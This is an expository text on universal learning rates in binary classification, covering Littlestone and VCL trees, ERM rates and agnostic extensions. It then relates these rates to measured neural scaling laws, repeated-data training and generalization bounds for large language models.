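If H has infinite VC dimension, no learner has a worst-case guarantee in binary classification, because for every n there is some distribution on 2n points that it does badly on. But that distribution changes with n. Suppose the college's students come from 2,000 equally common types, and the learner memorises the outcome of every type it sees. After 1,000 students, it has not seen about 61% of the types. If the sample grows to 20,000 and the distribution stays fixed, that share falls to about 0.005%.

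Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, study this kind of convergence. Their learning curve is the expected risk as a function of n for one fixed distribution, and their definition of a rate differs from the worst-case one only in the order of the quantifiers:

- Uniform rate r(n): there are a learner and a constant C such that, for every distribution and every n, the expected risk is at most C·r(n).
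- Universal rate r(n): there is a learner such that, for every distribution, there are constants C and c for which the expected risk is at most C·r(cn) for every n.

In both cases a single learner has to work for all distributions. For a universal rate, however, the constants may depend on the distribution.

### Exponential curves under a 1/n envelope

Suppose H contains two rules that disagree on a share ε of students, and one of them is perfect. With probability (1 − ε)^n, the sample of n students includes none on whom the rules disagree, and the learner can only guess which rule is right. Its expected risk over all samples is therefore ½·ε·(1 − ε)^n.

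| Students | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 | Worst ε for each n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0018 | 0.00045 | 0.00005 | 0.0018 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000002 | 0.00018 | 0.000045 | 0.00018 |
| 10,000 | below 10^(-45) | 0.00000002 | 0.000018 | 0.000018 |

For any fixed ε, the risk falls exponentially as the sample grows. At each sample size n, the risk is highest when ε is about 1/n, so the worst-case risk is about 0.18/n, although no single distribution has a learning curve of that shape.

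The same happens for every finite H in the realizable case. If |H| is the number of rules and ε is the smallest positive risk among them, then by the earlier union bound, ERM's expected risk is at most |H|·(1 − ε)^n. In general, the expected risk can't fall faster than exponentially. For example, if half of all students are disputed, a sample of n students misses all the disputed ones with probability 2^(-n).

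### Three possible rates

For infinite H, Bousquet and colleagues prove that the best universal rate in realizable binary classification is always e^(-n), 1/n or arbitrarily slow. They count a problem as realizable even if no rule in H has zero risk, as long as H contains rules with risk arbitrarily close to zero. "Arbitrarily slow" means that some learner's risk goes to zero for every distribution, but for any learner and any rate, there is a distribution for which the learner's risk exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

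The rate depends on which of two kinds of infinite tree H has. A Littlestone tree, from the theory of online learning, is a binary tree with an input at each node and two branches below it, labeled 0 and 1. For every finite path down from the root, some rule in H must give each input on the path the label of the branch taken there. If H has no infinite Littlestone tree, the rate is e^(-n).

Thresholds on a real-valued score have such a tree. It starts at 0.5, moves to 0.25 if the rule predicts graduation there and to 0.75 if not, and keeps halving the interval forever. If scores are whole numbers from 0 upwards, the tree must end, because once a rule predicts graduation at a score of x, its threshold is one of the x + 1 numbers from 0 to x, and finitely many rules cannot produce every branch of an infinite tree. Whole-number thresholds therefore have an exponential rate.

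An infinite Littlestone tree rules out any rate faster than 1/n. Suppose a coin toss at each node picks a path down the tree, and the first student on the path has probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. A sample of n students typically reaches a depth of about log₂ n. The students further down have a total probability of order 1/n, and the sample contains no information about their labels. Bousquet and colleagues show that, for any learner, some path gives a fixed distribution under which the expected risk is at least 1/(32n) for infinitely many n.

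The second kind, a VCL tree (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone), has one input at the root, two at each node on the next level, three at each node on the level after that, and so on. Each node has a branch for every possible labelling of its inputs, so each path passes through larger and larger shattered sets. The rate is 1/n if H has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, and arbitrarily slow if H has an infinite VCL tree.

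The set of all rules on infinitely many student types has an infinite VCL tree. A learner can memorise the types it has seen, but it has to guess about the rest. If the j-th type has probability proportional to j^(-a) for some a > 1, the types still unseen after n samples have a total probability of order n^(-(1−1/a)). This is n^(-1/2) for a = 2 and n^(-1/11) for a = 1.1, and the decay is even slower for distributions with heavier tails. Individual learning curves in this class can therefore be power laws, like many of the curves measured for neural networks.

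A finite VC dimension rules out an infinite VCL tree, but a class can be learned at a fast rate without one. Suppose student types come in groups of one, two, three and so on, and each rule predicts that some set of types within one group will drop out. The VC dimension is infinite because the rules shatter every group. But a single dropout in the sample identifies the group and leaves only finitely many possible rules, so the universal rate is exponential.

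### How the exponential-rate learner works

The learner starts from a game in which an opponent presents students one at a time. The learner predicts each student's outcome, and the opponent then reveals it. The opponent may choose the outcomes during the game, as long as some rule in H fits all of them so far.

With whole-number thresholds, the learner can predict that nobody graduates until its first mistake, on a graduate with score x. After that, it takes a majority vote among the thresholds still possible. Each further mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most log₂(x + 1) more mistakes. The total is finite, but the learner can't bound it in advance because x has no upper limit.

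Bousquet and colleagues extend this strategy to every H without an infinite Littlestone tree. They use ordinal numbers, which continue the whole numbers beyond infinity, to measure how much of the tree remains. Each mistake lowers the ordinal, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends, so the number of mistakes is finite.

On random data, this learner eventually reaches zero risk, but the time it takes may have a heavy tail. To get an exponential rate, Bousquet and colleagues split the data into batches, train a separate copy of the learner on each and take a majority vote. Suppose a batch of 100 students is enough for a copy to reach zero risk with probability at least 3/4. With 10,000 students there are 100 batches, and by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that at least half of the copies fail to reach zero risk is at most exp(−100/8), or about 4 in a million. With 20,000 students,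 the bound is about 1 in 70 billion.

The college doesn't know that 100 is a suitable batch size, so the learner estimates one. It trains copies on batches from the first half of the data and tests them on the second half. It then uses the smallest batch size for which fewer than a quarter of the copies make any mistake.

The learner can reach the rate 1/n by doing less. For some k, it learns to rule out at least one pattern of labels for every group of k students. From then on, the problem behaves as if the VC dimension were less than k, and a known method that uses only label patterns gives this rate.

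### ERM has four rates

ERM can be much slower than these learners. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, study the worst ERM rule for each H, which breaks ties as badly as possible. In the realizable case they find four rates:

- e^(-n) if H is finite.
- 1/n if H is infinite but has no infinite star-eluder sequence.
- log n/n if H has an infinite star-eluder sequence and a finite VC dimension.
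- Arbitrarily slow, at best, if the VC dimension is infinite.

A star-eluder sequence is a sequence of labelled students in blocks of size one, two, three and so on. For each student in a block, some rule must fit all earlier blocks and every other student in the block, but mislabel that student. This condition resembles the one used to define the star number, which determines when every ERM rule has a worst-case rate of 1/n. But Hanneke and Xu show that a class with an infinite star number may have no infinite star-eluder sequence, because its stars may have different central rules.

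Whole-number thresholds are an example of how ERM loses the exponential rate. Suppose a student scores t with probability 2^(-t), for t = 1, 2, 3, …, and nobody graduates. The worst ERM rule places the threshold just above the highest score in the sample, so it wrongly predicts that a new student will graduate if they beat that score. A new student does so with probability about 0.7/n. The learner from the game predicts that nobody graduates and is never wrong. If there is a true threshold that some students reach, ERM also has an exponential rate.

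ERM can even learn arbitrarily slowly when an exponential rate is possible. In an example from Bousquet and colleagues, student types come in groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each rule predicts that at least half of the types in one group will drop out. Suppose nobody drops out and 1% of students belong to a group with about a billion types. Until the sample contains more than half of these types, some rule for this group fits the sample perfectly but has a risk of at least 0.005. Seeing that many types takes more than 50 billion students on average. Other groups can be rarer but far larger, which makes the learning curve as slow as we like. A learner that predicts no dropouts until it sees one avoids the problem, and one dropout again leaves only finitely many rules.

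### Noisy outcomes

*A Theory of Universal Learning* covers only the realizable case. In January 2026, Hanneke and Moran extended it to agnostic binary classification and found four optimal rates for the excess risk. The rate is e^(-n) if H is finite. If H is infinite, the rate depends on the same trees as before. It is e^(-o(n)) if H has no infinite Littlestone tree, o(n^(-1/2)) if it has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, and arbitrarily slow if it has an infinite VCL tree.

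The notation e^(-o(n)) means a nearly exponential rate. For any function ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n, some learner attains the rate e^(-ψ(n)), but no learner attains e^(-n) for every distribution. Noise makes learning harder because one student graduating no longer proves that the threshold is at or below that student's score.

A rate of o(n^(-1/2)) means that, for every distribution, the excess risk becomes negligible compared with 1/√n as n grows. The improvement can be small. For example, a rate of 1/(√n·log log n) qualifies, and for a million students it gives about 0.0004 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants.

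If a rule outside H is better than every rule in H, a learner can use a method that converges to the best rule of any kind. The learner's excess risk relative to H then eventually becomes negative. Hanneke and Moran's learner includes such a method and uses the trees for the remaining distributions.

Hanneke and Xu found that the size of H and its VC dimension determine which of the three agnostic rates mentioned at the start applies to ERM. The table compares all four settings.

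| Rules in H | Best learner, realizable | Worst ERM, realizable | Best learner, agnostic | Worst ERM, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | e^(-n) | e^(-n) | e^(-n) | e^(-n) |
| Thresholds on whole-number scores | e^(-n) | 1/n | e^(-o(n)) | o(n^(-1/2)) |
| Exactly one of infinitely many types drops out | e^(-n) | log n/n | e^(-o(n)) | o(n^(-1/2)) |
| At least half of one group drops out | e^(-n) | Arbitrarily slow | e^(-o(n)) | Arbitrarily slow |
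| Thresholds on real-valued scores | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(-1/2)) | o(n^(-1/2)) |
| Lines in the plane | 1/n | log n/n | o(n^(-1/2)) | o(n^(-1/2)) |
| All rules on infinitely many types | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

### Squared loss and other settings

A learner with the best worst-case rate can have a poor universal rate, which is its rate when the distribution stays fixed as n grows. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) shows this for squared loss and a finite set of M predictors. Audibert's star algorithm has the optimal worst-case rate of (log M)/n, but for some distributions its excess risk does not fall exponentially. ERM has a slower worst-case rate of √((log M)/n), but for each fixed distribution its probability of failing to pick a best predictor falls exponentially in n.

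In one example, each outcome is a fair coin toss. One predictor always outputs ½, which is optimal, and the other outputs 1 for half of the students and 0 for the rest. The star algorithm mixes the two, giving the bad predictor a weight equal to the average of n random signs, or zero if that average is negative. A weight of λ gives an excess risk of λ²/4, so the expected excess risk is exactly 1/(8n), no matter how clear the evidence against the bad predictor becomes.

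Q-aggregation attains both rates. It chooses weights to minimise the average of the mixture's empirical risk and the weighted average of the predictors' own empirical risks. In the example, the bad predictor's weight at the minimum is zero unless the average of the random signs exceeds ¼, which by Hoeffding's inequality happens with probability at most exp(−n/32).

For some countably infinite sets of predictors, no learner can have both a worst-case excess risk that goes to zero and a fully exponential rate for every fixed distribution. Høgsgaard and colleagues describe the trade-off with a function φ(n) of the sample size n. Ignoring constants, if the worst-case excess risk is at most 1/φ(n), then for some fixed distribution the probability of positive excess risk is at least exp(−n/φ(n)) for infinitely many n. With φ(n) = √n, a learner can have a worst-case rate of n^(-1/2) and a probability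 of positive excess risk of about exp(−√n). A fully exponential rate requires φ to stay bounded, and then the worst-case guarantee does not go to zero.

The list of possible rates is short partly because the loss is 0 or 1. Høgsgaard and colleagues report that earlier work on realizable regression found infinitely many possible rates for absolute loss. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (2026) shows that when the loss is a distance that may be unbounded, learning can fail to converge at all. The obstacle is an infinite Littlestone tree in which the gap between the two labels at a node grows without limit with depth.

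*Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) studies a learner that knows the inputs in advance and predicts their labels one at a time. It finds three cases: over T rounds, the learner can keep its mistakes to a constant number, can keep them to order log T, or cannot make the fraction of mistakes approach zero as T grows. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) applies the same definitions of a rate to sellers who learn from buyers' valuations.

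### Constants that depend on the distribution

The college can't work out how many students it needs from a universal rate alone, as with the two rules of nearly equal risk at the start. For ERM over 1,000 rules in the agnostic setting, Hanneke and Moran's bound is 2·|H|·exp(−nε²/2), where ε is the gap between the best and next-best risk. The bound falls below 0.05 at about 212,000 students if ε is 0.01, and at about 21 million if ε is 0.001.

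The rate can also depend on details that make no difference in practice. In the realizable case, ERM over lines in the plane has a universal rate of log n/n. But if the college records grade averages to two decimal places on a scale from 0 to 4, and ACT scores from 1 to 36, there are only 14,436 possible pairs. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, lines can label these in at most about 5 × 10¹¹ ways, so H is effectively finite and the rate is exponential. However, the exponential bound |H|·(1 − ε)^n, where ε is the smallest positive risk, falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 27/ε. If ε is one in a million, that is 27 million students.

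Before the fast decline starts, the learning curve may look like one with a slower rate. Suppose we cut off the scores in the earlier threshold example at 20 and rescale the probabilities. ERM now has an exponential rate, because its risk is zero as soon as the sample contains a student with a score of 20. But only about one student in a million has that score, so for samples of up to about 100,000 students, the learning curve is almost the same as in the original example, where the rate was 1/n.

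Bousquet and colleagues argue that universal rates are nevertheless closer to practice. Engineers usually train on larger and larger samples from one source and plot the test error, which gives a learning curve for a fixed distribution. To observe the worst-case rate, they would have to repeat this for many distributions and keep only the largest error at each sample size. Bousquet and colleagues also cite experiments by Cohn and Tesauro in the early 1990s, where errors fell much faster than the worst-case theory predicts. Hanneke and Moran argue that universal rates can also guide the design of algorithms, since they separate optimal learners from suboptimal ones.

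The objection about constants applies less to the lower bounds. The 1/(32n) bound has the same constant for every learner and every H with an infinite Littlestone tree, although it is guaranteed only for infinitely many n. Bousquet and colleagues also cite a 1998 result by Antos and Lugosi that for every d, some H of VC dimension d allows no real improvement over the worst-case rate. For such an H, every learner has a fixed distribution on which its risk is at least of order d/n for infinitely many n.

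For some upper bounds, the constant need not depend on the distribution either. Hanneke and Xu derive such constants for ERM from two further dimensions of H, but the bounds hold only once n is large enough, and how large n must be still depends on the distribution.

The college can check its rule on new students without knowing any of these constants. If the rule makes no mistakes on m of them, its risk is below about 3/m with 95% confidence. But even if the true risk falls exponentially, this bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/m. With 10,000 new students, the college cannot distinguish a risk of 10^(-5) from one of 10^(-45).

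## Do trained neural networks follow these rates?

Most published learning curves for neural networks are close to power laws over the range tested, but their exponents are well below the ½ and 1 of the classical theory.

### Measured learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error changes with sample size n in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained networks on samples that roughly doubled in size each time, and for each sample they searched for the network size that did best on held-out data. On very small samples, the image classifiers did little better than random guessing. With more data, the errors in all four areas fell as a power of n, with exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. Better network designs lowered the errors but hardly changed the exponents.

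Later work has focused on language models, which assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models on 22 million to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss fell with an exponent of 0.095 when only the amount of data limited it (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020).

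Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, varied both the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms, which make up the reducible loss, come from having too few parameters and too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues reported β = 0.28, or 0.285 before rounding. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published figure and obtained β = 0.366 (standard error 0.02). The original fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit.

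| Curve | Exponent | Data needed to halve the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Classical rate 1/n | 1 | 2 times |
| Classical rate n^(-1/2) | 0.5 | 4 times |
| Language, data term only (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 0.366 | 6.7 times |
| Image classification error (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.309 | 9.4 times |
| Speech recognition error (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation error (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.128 | 225 times |
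| Language, whole loss (Kaplan and colleagues) | 0.095 | 1,500 times |
| Language, whole loss (Hestness and colleagues) | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

The last two rows are misleading, because those fits have no constant E. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, E is 1.82 nats, and a very large model has a loss of 2.88 nats after a billion tokens and 2.28 after ten billion. No amount of data could halve the loss of 2.88, because the loss cannot fall below E. A power law without a constant, fitted to these two points, has an exponent of 0.10, close to Kaplan's value, although the data term falls with exponent 0.366. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out E can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

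### How certain the exponents are

Within two standard errors of 0.366, halving the data term takes between 5.5 and 8.4 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a much narrower interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for a related exponent that describes how model size should grow with computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-read the same figure at the full precision of the file and obtained an interval about 0.045 wide. It did not change the main recommendation, which is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion.

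Standard errors describe only the fits near the best one. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for every curve of Hoffmann's form that fitted at least as well as the one the usual procedure returned. They extrapolated these curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data. The resulting estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Part of this spread arose because the usual procedure had missed the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best fit still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

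The fitted β depends especially on E, the unavoidable part of the loss, because a higher E means the rest of the loss must fall faster. Hoffmann's fit has E = 1.69 and β = 0.285, and the refit has E = 1.82 and β = 0.366.

### Why these curves are not direct tests

In the theory, the learner minimises the empirical risk R_n on a fixed sample. Most large language models instead train on most of their text only once. The loss on each new batch, computed before the update, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the current model's risk. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that training for a single pass never reaches the empirical minimiser.

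They instead compare β with the n^(-1/2) rate of stochastic gradient methods and note that β implies much slower convergence. But the earlier proof of that rate required a convex loss, and a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

Kaplan's models saw data repeatedly. The standard run of 250,000 steps processed about 131 billion tokens, nearly six times the size of the largest dataset. In the limited-data experiments, Kaplan and colleagues stopped training early to prevent overfitting, so those models did not minimise R_n either.

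The classical rates also keep H fixed while n grows. Hoffmann's recommendation amounts to about 20 tokens per parameter at every scale. A bound of order √(N/D) then stays at about 0.22 however much data there is. Under the refitted formula, halving the reducible loss at this ratio takes about seven times as many tokens and seven times as many parameters, and so about 49 times as much computation.

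Hestness and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they kept the size of a translation network fixed. Fits that included a constant term gave exponents of 0.36 for a network with 17 million parameters and 0.30 for one with 48 million. Both are below ½, but the full dataset had only about 130 million tokens in each language, or three to eight per parameter. A sample this small may not show a rate that holds for fixed H and very large n. The theory also requires independent samples, and tokens from the same sentence are not independent.

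### Training on repeated data

When new text runs out, developers can train for several epochs, or passes over the same data. The empirical problem then matters again, because a model can lower its loss on the sample without improving on new text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a 2023 finding that training for up to about four epochs worked almost as well as using fresh data, that further epochs helped until about the sixteenth, and that the gains ended at 40.

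*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured how the value of a repeated token depends on model size. It trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each with models of the same size that saw every token once. For example, if four epochs over a billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 2.8 billion, the three billion repeated tokens have replaced 1.8 billion fresh ones, so each is worth 0.6 of a fresh token.

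In a second epoch, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh ones. After that, the value of a repeated token depended on the total number of training tokens per parameter, counting repeats. By eight epochs, the average value had fallen to zero or below at five tokens per parameter but was still about 0.65 at 300.

Chai and Xiong also compared repeated data with an equal number of fresh tokens. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

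0.0203 · z^1.07, where z = (R − 1)·N/U

R is the number of epochs, U is the number of different tokens and N here is the total number of parameters. With a billion different tokens and 250 million parameters, the added loss is about 0.015 bits per byte after four epochs and 0.084 after sixteen. Because N is in the numerator, larger models overfit sooner on the same data. In separate experiments with a fixed dataset, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with two billion.

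For half a billion unique tokens, the fitted formulas give the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Beyond that point, a larger model or more epochs raises the loss. These numbers hold for one training recipe, and regularisation can change them. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights towards zero during training, cut overfitting by about 70%. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, randomly masked parts of the input and estimated that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) uses spare computing power to train several models and combine them.

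The outcome depends on more than the sample and the size of the model. When Chai and Xiong split the data into parts and repeated each part several times before moving to the next, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, although every count was the same. The empirical problem P_n was also the same, so a theory based only on P_n and its minimisers cannot explain the difference.

Repeating examples can even work better than adding new ones. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this for fine-tuning, a later stage of training, on long written-out chains of reasoning.

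### Explanations for small exponents

#### The dimension of the data

Under the rate n^(-2s/(2s+D)) for targets of smoothness s in D dimensions, an exponent of 0.366 corresponds to about 3.5 dimensions if s = 1, or 7 if s = 2. To test this explanation, researchers would have to measure D and s independently of the learning curve, but text has no obvious equivalent of either.

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, measured the dimension inside trained networks. Each layer represents an input as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and embeddings often vary in far fewer ways than the list has numbers. Using the Wasserstein rates of Weed and Bach, they bound the gap between risk and empirical risk by a term of order n^(-1/(d+ε)), for any ε > 0, plus terms for sampling error and label noise. Here d is the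 dimension of a layer's embeddings, and the constant depends on how strongly the later layers can amplify a small change in the embedding.

For image classifiers on two standard datasets, classes whose final embeddings had a higher dimension had a larger gap between training and test error. For large pretrained image and language models, a lower dimension was associated with higher test accuracy. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues narrowed one layer of a network from 100 units to 10. The dimension fell, but a bound on the later layers' amplification rose, and the gap did not shrink consistently.

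These correlations are useful for comparing models, but the theorem doesn't explain them. It applies to a fixed model and independent data, where Hoeffding's inequality already gives a rate of n^(-1/2) for bounded losses in any dimension. Training data are harder to handle because the model depends on them, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

#### Eigenvalue decay

The earlier rates for kernel methods were all faster than n^(-1/2) because they relied on the target lying in H. Otherwise, the rate can be much slower. Suppose the target's squared weight on the kernel's j-th function falls like j^(-b), with b > 1, and that n noise-free examples are enough to learn the weights on roughly the first n functions. The remaining error is the sum of the other squared weights, which is about n^(-(b−1)), so b = 1.366 would give the exponent in the refit.

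This theory predicts the whole learning curve when the kernel and target are known, but a trained network has no fixed kernel. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) object in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that language models learn new features during training. They also point out that kernel methods fail to learn even simple artificial grammars.

#### Skills in order of frequency

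Cagnetta and colleagues trace another explanation to Michaud and colleagues (2023), who proposed that a network learns separate skills or facts whose frequencies follow a power law. Suppose the j-th skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to j^(-a), with a > 1, and that a network acquires a skill after seeing a fixed number of examples of it. The skills still missing after n examples then contribute a loss of order n^(-(1−1/a)), as unseen types do for a college that memorises student types. The total loss can fall smoothly even if the network acquires each skill suddenly.

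If each skill also takes up a fixed number of parameters, the loss from a limited model size is of order N^(-(a−1)). The refit's size exponent of 0.348 gives a = 1.348, which predicts a data exponent of 0.26. The measured value is 0.366, so the simplest version of the explanation does not fit. This is weak evidence, though, because such fits are ambiguous. Other researchers have proved that the mechanism works in artificial problems, such as learning many separate logical tasks at once.

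#### How far back a model can look

Cagnetta and colleagues instead predict the exponent from statistics of the text. The correlation between two tokens k places apart falls like k^(-β), where β is no longer Hoffmann's exponent. A sample of n tokens measures correlations with an error of order n^(-1/2), so it reveals them only up to a distance of about n^(1/(2β)). If the uncertainty about the next token falls like k^(-γ) as the model takes k previous tokens into account, the reducible loss is of order

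n^(-γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which predicts an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the prediction is 0.141 ± 0.025. The learning curves of models they trained from scratch agreed with both predictions over most of the range. This is a stronger test than the others because they did not fit γ or β to the learning curves. But they compared the predictions with the slope of the whole loss, without subtracting the part that no model can avoid, and their largest samples revealed correlations over only a few tens of tokens.

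#### Causes that do not depend on the data

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents come from general features of training and that the data affect only the constants. It derives an exponent of 1/3 from softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities. This exponent is within two standard errors of the refit but much larger than those Cagnetta and colleagues measured. An unavoidable loss in their curves could account for some of the difference.

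Barkeshli and colleagues trained models to predict random walks on networks of points. Even when the data had no power laws built in, power laws fitted the learning curves about as well as they fit those for language. A power-law learning curve is therefore not enough to show that the data contain a power law.

### Numerical guarantees for large models

Classical bounds that count parameters are usually uninformative for large networks. A bound on a language model's loss is called vacuous if it is no lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained the first bounds below this level, but only for models so heavily compressed that they performed badly. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted tokens instead of documents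 as observations, which allowed much milder compression, and obtained non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened this approach. Their starting point is the union bound. If we round each of N parameters to b bits, there are at most 2^(bN) possible models, and the logarithm of that number, divided by the number of tokens D, is

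C = (N/D)·b·log 2

For b = 3 and 20 tokens per parameter, C is about 1/9. With V = 50,000 possible tokens, the largest term in the bound is C·log V ≈ 1.2 nats. Limiting the worst possible loss adds √(2C) ≈ 0.47, and rounding and the variation of the losses add about 0.13. The bound is therefore 1.8 nats above the training loss, which is about 2. Earlier bounds had √C instead of C in the largest term, and this one improves on them by using the variance of the losses, as Bernstein's inequality does.

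*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) replaces the parameter count with the number of features active inside the model, about 16,000 to 24,000. The table compares the bounds in bits per token.

| Model | Measured loss | Bound | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical case (Finzi and colleagues) | 2.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| GPT-2 Small (*Sparse Semantic Dimension*) | 7.37 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
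| Gemma-2B (*Sparse Semantic Dimension*) | 6.43 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The bound of Finzi and colleagues is the closest of these to the measured loss, but it exceeds that loss by 2.6 bits, whereas the actual gap between training and test loss is usually close to zero in single-pass training. The bound applies to a rounded and slightly smoothed version of the model. It also averages over the contexts in the training data and redraws only the next token, so it gives no guarantee for new documents.

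At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the largest term of this bound does not shrink as models grow. Finzi and colleagues therefore also estimated how much information a model absorbs from its data, using the fall in its loss during training. This estimate grew only as the square root of the number of parameters, so a bound based on it improves with scale. For the models they tested, with up to about 7 billion parameters, this new bound was still weaker than the bound based on the bit count. They expect the estimated information to fall below the bit count at 20 to 30 billion parameters.

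A held-out test gives a much tighter guarantee. If we mix a uniform distribution over tokens into a model's predictions with 1% weight, its loss on any token is at most 15.4 nats. By Hoeffding's inequality, we can then be 95% confident that the true risk is at most 0.06 nats above the average loss on 100,000 independent new documents. This works for a model of any size, but it doesn't explain why the training loss was a good guide to the test loss.
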